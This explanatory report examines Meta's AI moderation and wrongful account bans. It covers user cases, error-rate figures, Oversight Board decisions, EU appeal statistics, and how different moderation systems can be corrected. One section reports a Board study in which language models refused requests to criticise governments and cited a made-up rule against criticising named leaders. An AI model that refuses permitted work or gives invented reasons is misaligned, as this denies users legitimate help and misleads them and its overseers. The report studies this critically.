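Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays her story from the New York Times. Another user in the same report, Athenia Rodney, had her community group's accounts seized by hackers, then lost the accounts over alleged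 child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents and wrote to its staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, Meta told her only that the account "doesn't follow our rules" and closed her appeal within minutes. She could reach AI chatbots but no person. If she described the notice correctly, she had nothing specific to dispute, though her story can't prove that the ban was wrong.

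More than 500 people took similar complaints to the BBC in 2025. Meta declined to comment on the general problem but often lifted a ban when the BBC asked about that case, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted. Meta evidently decided on review that those bans were not justified. But journalists tend to pick the strongest cases, so we can't infer much about the other complaints from their success rate.

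The clearest mistake came in October 2026, when Meta disabled the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement against President Trump. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches. The Oversight Board (2026), an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, replied that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. It asked why the account wasn't in cross-check, a programme that guarantees important civic accounts a human review before Meta acts.

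Some critics suspect censorship, and Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that the bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. Complaints alone can't establish whether Meta's systems are biased, because some groups may complain more readily or get more press. To test for bias, an auditor would need a random sample of bans, with error rates for each group.

### Measured rates

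Meta hasn't published an error rate for account bans in its main integrity report. Its figure of under 0.1% wrongly removed covers only content. Meta also disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025. Such a short failure can be hard to see in a quarterly average. If wrong removals doubled for three days out of 92, the quarter's total would rise by only about 3%.

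According to Constantin, a Meta spokesman said the company's newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. The spokesman also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. The 13% is relative, so it could mean 87 mistakes per 1,000 decisions instead of 100, or 8.7 instead of 10. A user can't check which tool banned her unless the notice identifies it.

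The best outside figures come from the *Transparency Report* (2026) by Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's certified dispute bodies. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram bans, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them.

| Platform | Bans overturned after review | Bans upheld after review | Share overturned |
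|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 25 | 31 | 45% |
| Instagram | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| TikTok | 14 | 42 | 25% |

For Meta's two platforms together, that makes 31 of 76, or 41%. Those 76 weren't a random sample of the disputes, because Meta determined which cases the centre could examine. For instance, Meta may have supplied the content mostly where its records were good, and those bans may have been sounder than the rest. Even with a random sample of 76, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 52%.

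When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. It did so in 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions of all kinds. A default decision shows only that the platform did not supply the evidence. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the cases it could review, but counting defaults as errors would raise that rate to 88%. Default decisions also do little for users, because the centre's decisions don't bind platforms.

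### The Oversight Board's first account ban

The Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, on 4 June 2026. The account had more than 70,000 followers, and its owner had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta banned the account in 2025 and later referred the case to the Board, which upheld the ban because the threats were credible and severe.

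The Board was much more critical of how Meta reached that result. The journalist had to complain to acquaintances who worked at Meta. In its first internal review, Meta removed a post with a sexual slur, and it identified the threats only in a second review. A target without such contacts would have had no recourse. The Board added that the delay was unfair to the account's owner too, since earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

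More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many wrote that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others reported losing their accounts after strangers broke into them, or having their appeals refused within moments. The Board didn't investigate these comments individually, and it calls the experiences with appeals anecdotal. The comments identify ways the process can fail, but they don't measure how often it does.

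### Strikes and egregious violations

The Board describes two tracks to a permanent ban. On the first, Meta counts strikes. A violation may add a standard or a severe strike, and strikes expire after a year. The penalties increase with the count, and Meta disables an account that reaches the limit for either kind. The second track, which the Board calls "one and done", allows a ban after a single "egregious" violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material or a serious threat. Together they amount to a short rule:

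```
disable = standard_strikes >= N
          OR severe_strikes >= M
          OR egregious_violation
```

The first two conditions are as explicit as any rule in Discord's rule engine, but the third depends on judgment. Meta told the Board that it considers factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board finds so broad that two reviewers could reach very different results. The Board also warns that overly prescriptive guidance can make reviewers miss threats that take an unexpected form, so it wants more detailed criteria that still let reviewers consider context.

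In the journalist's case, Meta used the second track. The account was close to the strike limit but hadn't reached it. Meta had restricted it ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but on Instagram these restrictions only stopped the owner from broadcasting live. Instagram offers live broadcasting only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers, and many of those accounts never use it. Instagram has no temporary suspension between that mild penalty and a permanent ban.

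Users can't easily learn any of this. Meta spreads its account rules over several pages, one of which gives the threshold for a 30-day restriction as five strikes and another as ten. It doesn't publish all the penalties that apply on Instagram. The digital-rights group SMEX, which submitted a comment in the case, wants Meta to put everything about account bans into one policy.

Explicit rules therefore don't help people who can't see them. An employee who has the limit and the list of strikes can easily audit a strike counter. Ault had neither, so it made no difference to her whether Meta had used a counter, a neural network or a person. To contest a ban under such a rule, a user needs both the rule and the values Meta entered into it, because a correct limit still produces a wrong ban if two of the strikes were mistakes.

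Discretion remains a problem when humans review accounts. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) concerns an Instagram account that a human reviewer banned after two users reported it. The Board took up the case on 2 December 2026. The account's profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. Meta would have removed the picture if the user had shared it as an ordinary post, but it took the profile picture as a sign that the whole account supported the group. A written rule could include this distinction, which a user would need to know about to argue that the picture had some other purpose.

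### The Board on language models

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI models in moderation and user support. The Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They expect real benefits if the plan works, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages that Meta has served poorly. But they worry that language models will in effect decide which speech stays up without human rights at the core of those decisions. They ask for regular audits of how the models actually perform, and they ask Meta to publish its test results.

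The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether ten commercial language models would write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, even though the researchers sent every request from Australia. The number of prompts was small, and the Board doesn't claim to know what caused the difference. These percentages don't predict moderation errors, because a model that refuses to write a protest flyer might still allow one on a platform.

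The reasons the models gave are more relevant to appeals. Some refused to write flyers criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote them about Donald Trump or King Charles. As far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed. If a moderation model gave a banned user a reason like this, she could use her only appeal to argue about a rule that had nothing to do with the decision. The Board found the inconsistency by changing only the leader's name in the request, but a user with one banned account can't run that comparison.

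### What 50 million reversals can show

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission. These figures cover many platforms and every kind of restriction, not just Meta or account bans.

Platforms recently filed about 3.8 billion statements of reasons in six months, which would be about 15 billion over two years at that pace. Those appeals would then cover about 1% of all decisions, and the successful ones about 0.3%. This estimate is rough because the pace has varied and the two sources may not count decisions in the same way.

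The 30% is therefore not the share of all decisions that were wrong. Two imaginary platforms can have the same reversal rate with very different error rates, even if every appeal reaches the right result:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong bans | 500 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrong bans | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals against correct bans | 700 | 700 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
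| Error rate | 5% | 20% |

On platform A, 60% of wrongly banned users appealed, but on platform B only 15% did, perhaps because the form was hard to find. A reversal rate also depends on how appeals are reviewed. If a platform reruns the same classifier on the same account, it will reverse almost nothing, however many mistakes it made the first time, so a low rate can mean either that the bans were accurate or that the appeal process doesn't catch errors.

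The figure does give a minimum number of mistakes. If most of the reversals were justified, platforms made tens of millions of mistakes that they later recognised themselves. To estimate how many other mistakes it made, a platform would need qualified people to review a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody appealed.

The Commission also reports that outside dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed in the first half of 2025. This rate is even less representative because it covers only users who cared enough to pursue a dispute outside the platform.

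### What makes an appeal work

The Board treated the June case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations to Meta. It instead set out principles for the whole industry:

- A notice should name the rule and the penalty, explain how to appeal, and disclose any role that automation or a government request played.
- Banned users should keep access to their record of violations and be able to download it.
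- An appeal should let the user write down her reasons and perhaps select an exception, such as satire or news reporting.
- Platforms should prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially after a single "egregious" violation.
- Public reports should count bans from strikes separately from bans for egregious violations, and break the figures down by region and language.

The Board based these principles mainly on users' complaints, though it also consulted outside experts. It didn't run an experiment comparing users who got a better notice or a human reviewer with users who didn't, so we can't tell from its decision how much each change would help. The case for some of the principles is mostly logical. For example, an appeal that accepts no new information can correct a careless reading, but not a decision that was reasonable given the facts available at the time.

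In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems didn't appear to let users supply explanations or supporting evidence, RTÉ reported. Meta has since offered changes to its reporting and complaint systems, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

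Cases at Appeals Centre Europe show more directly why the reviewer needs to see the content. A Romanian user whom TikTok had banned for hate speech won because TikTok sent the post and the centre found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok then implemented the decision. In the typical Meta case, the reviewers had no post to read. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they couldn't locate the content, even though the user had supplied all the agreed identifying details. Other times they sent different information, such as the text of the user's profile, which the centre found of little use.

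The centre asks for the last item that led to the ban, but even the right post may not be enough. It can settle a ban for one egregious violation, but a ban for accumulated strikes also depends on the earlier ones. If ten strikes lead to a ban, a user with exactly ten gets her account back by disproving one, but a user with twelve has to disprove three and needs the whole list to do so.

### One wrongly banned account, three systems

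The woman who posted "A man wrote to Dana Hill that he'd break her legs. Disgraceful." could lose her whole account if the platform's software misclassified the post as a severe threat.

| | End-to-end classifier | Rule layer | Policy-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the platform recorded | Score 0.97, threshold 0.95 | Threat: yes. Target: yes. Exception: no | "Violates", with a written reason |
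| What she can dispute | The result | The missing exception | The reading of her post or the policy |
| What would decide it | A new judgment of the post | The word "Disgraceful" | The post beside the exception in the policy |
| How to reach similar cases | Retrain the classifier | Fix the rule or the detector, then search the log | Revise the policy or change the model, then recheck old bans |

With the classifier, a careful reviewer can restore her account in a minute, but the classifier stays the same and would give a similar score to the next person who condemns a threat. Engineers can add her post to the training data, but one example among millions may not change the classifier's scores. The platform also has no record of which banned users condemned a threat and which made one, so to find similar mistakes it would have to review old bans one by one or search for posts that resemble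 hers.

With the rule layer, correcting "exception: no" to "yes" in her record reverses the ban, but it may not fix similar cases. If the software detected her condemnation but the rule didn't account for it, one edit to the rule fixes every similar case, and staff can search the log for past bans to lift. If the detector missed the condemnation, correcting her record reverses only her ban. Staff can still list every ban with the same three values for reviewers to check, but the list will also include real threats, and the detector will keep making the mistake until engineers improve it.

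With the policy-reading model, she can point to the exception and argue that her post meets it. A reviewer can decide that from the text, regardless of the model's written reason. If the policy was unclear, a better definition of condemnation may correct thousands of future decisions. It may also change decisions that were right, so the platform has to test the new wording on old cases first. If the policy was already clear, editing it may not help. Letting the model reconsider with her explanation attached is risky because someone who made a real threat can also claim he was condemning it.

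Rodney's situation is harder for all three systems. If hackers post illegal material from someone's account, the software may classify the material correctly and still ban the wrong person. Rereading the post can't reveal that mistake. The deciding evidence is in the sign-in records, which might show a login from an unfamiliar device shortly before the post appeared, and the platform holds those records, not the user.

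Staff can add a condition to a rule layer that sends a ban to a human reviewer when such a login came first, and they can search earlier bans for the same pattern if they have kept the data. A policy-reading model could also use the sign-in record if the platform includes it in the prompt. An end-to-end classifier that receives only posts would need new inputs and retraining. Until then, the owner of a hacked account must be able to report the break-in on appeal to someone who can see the sign-in record and restore the account.
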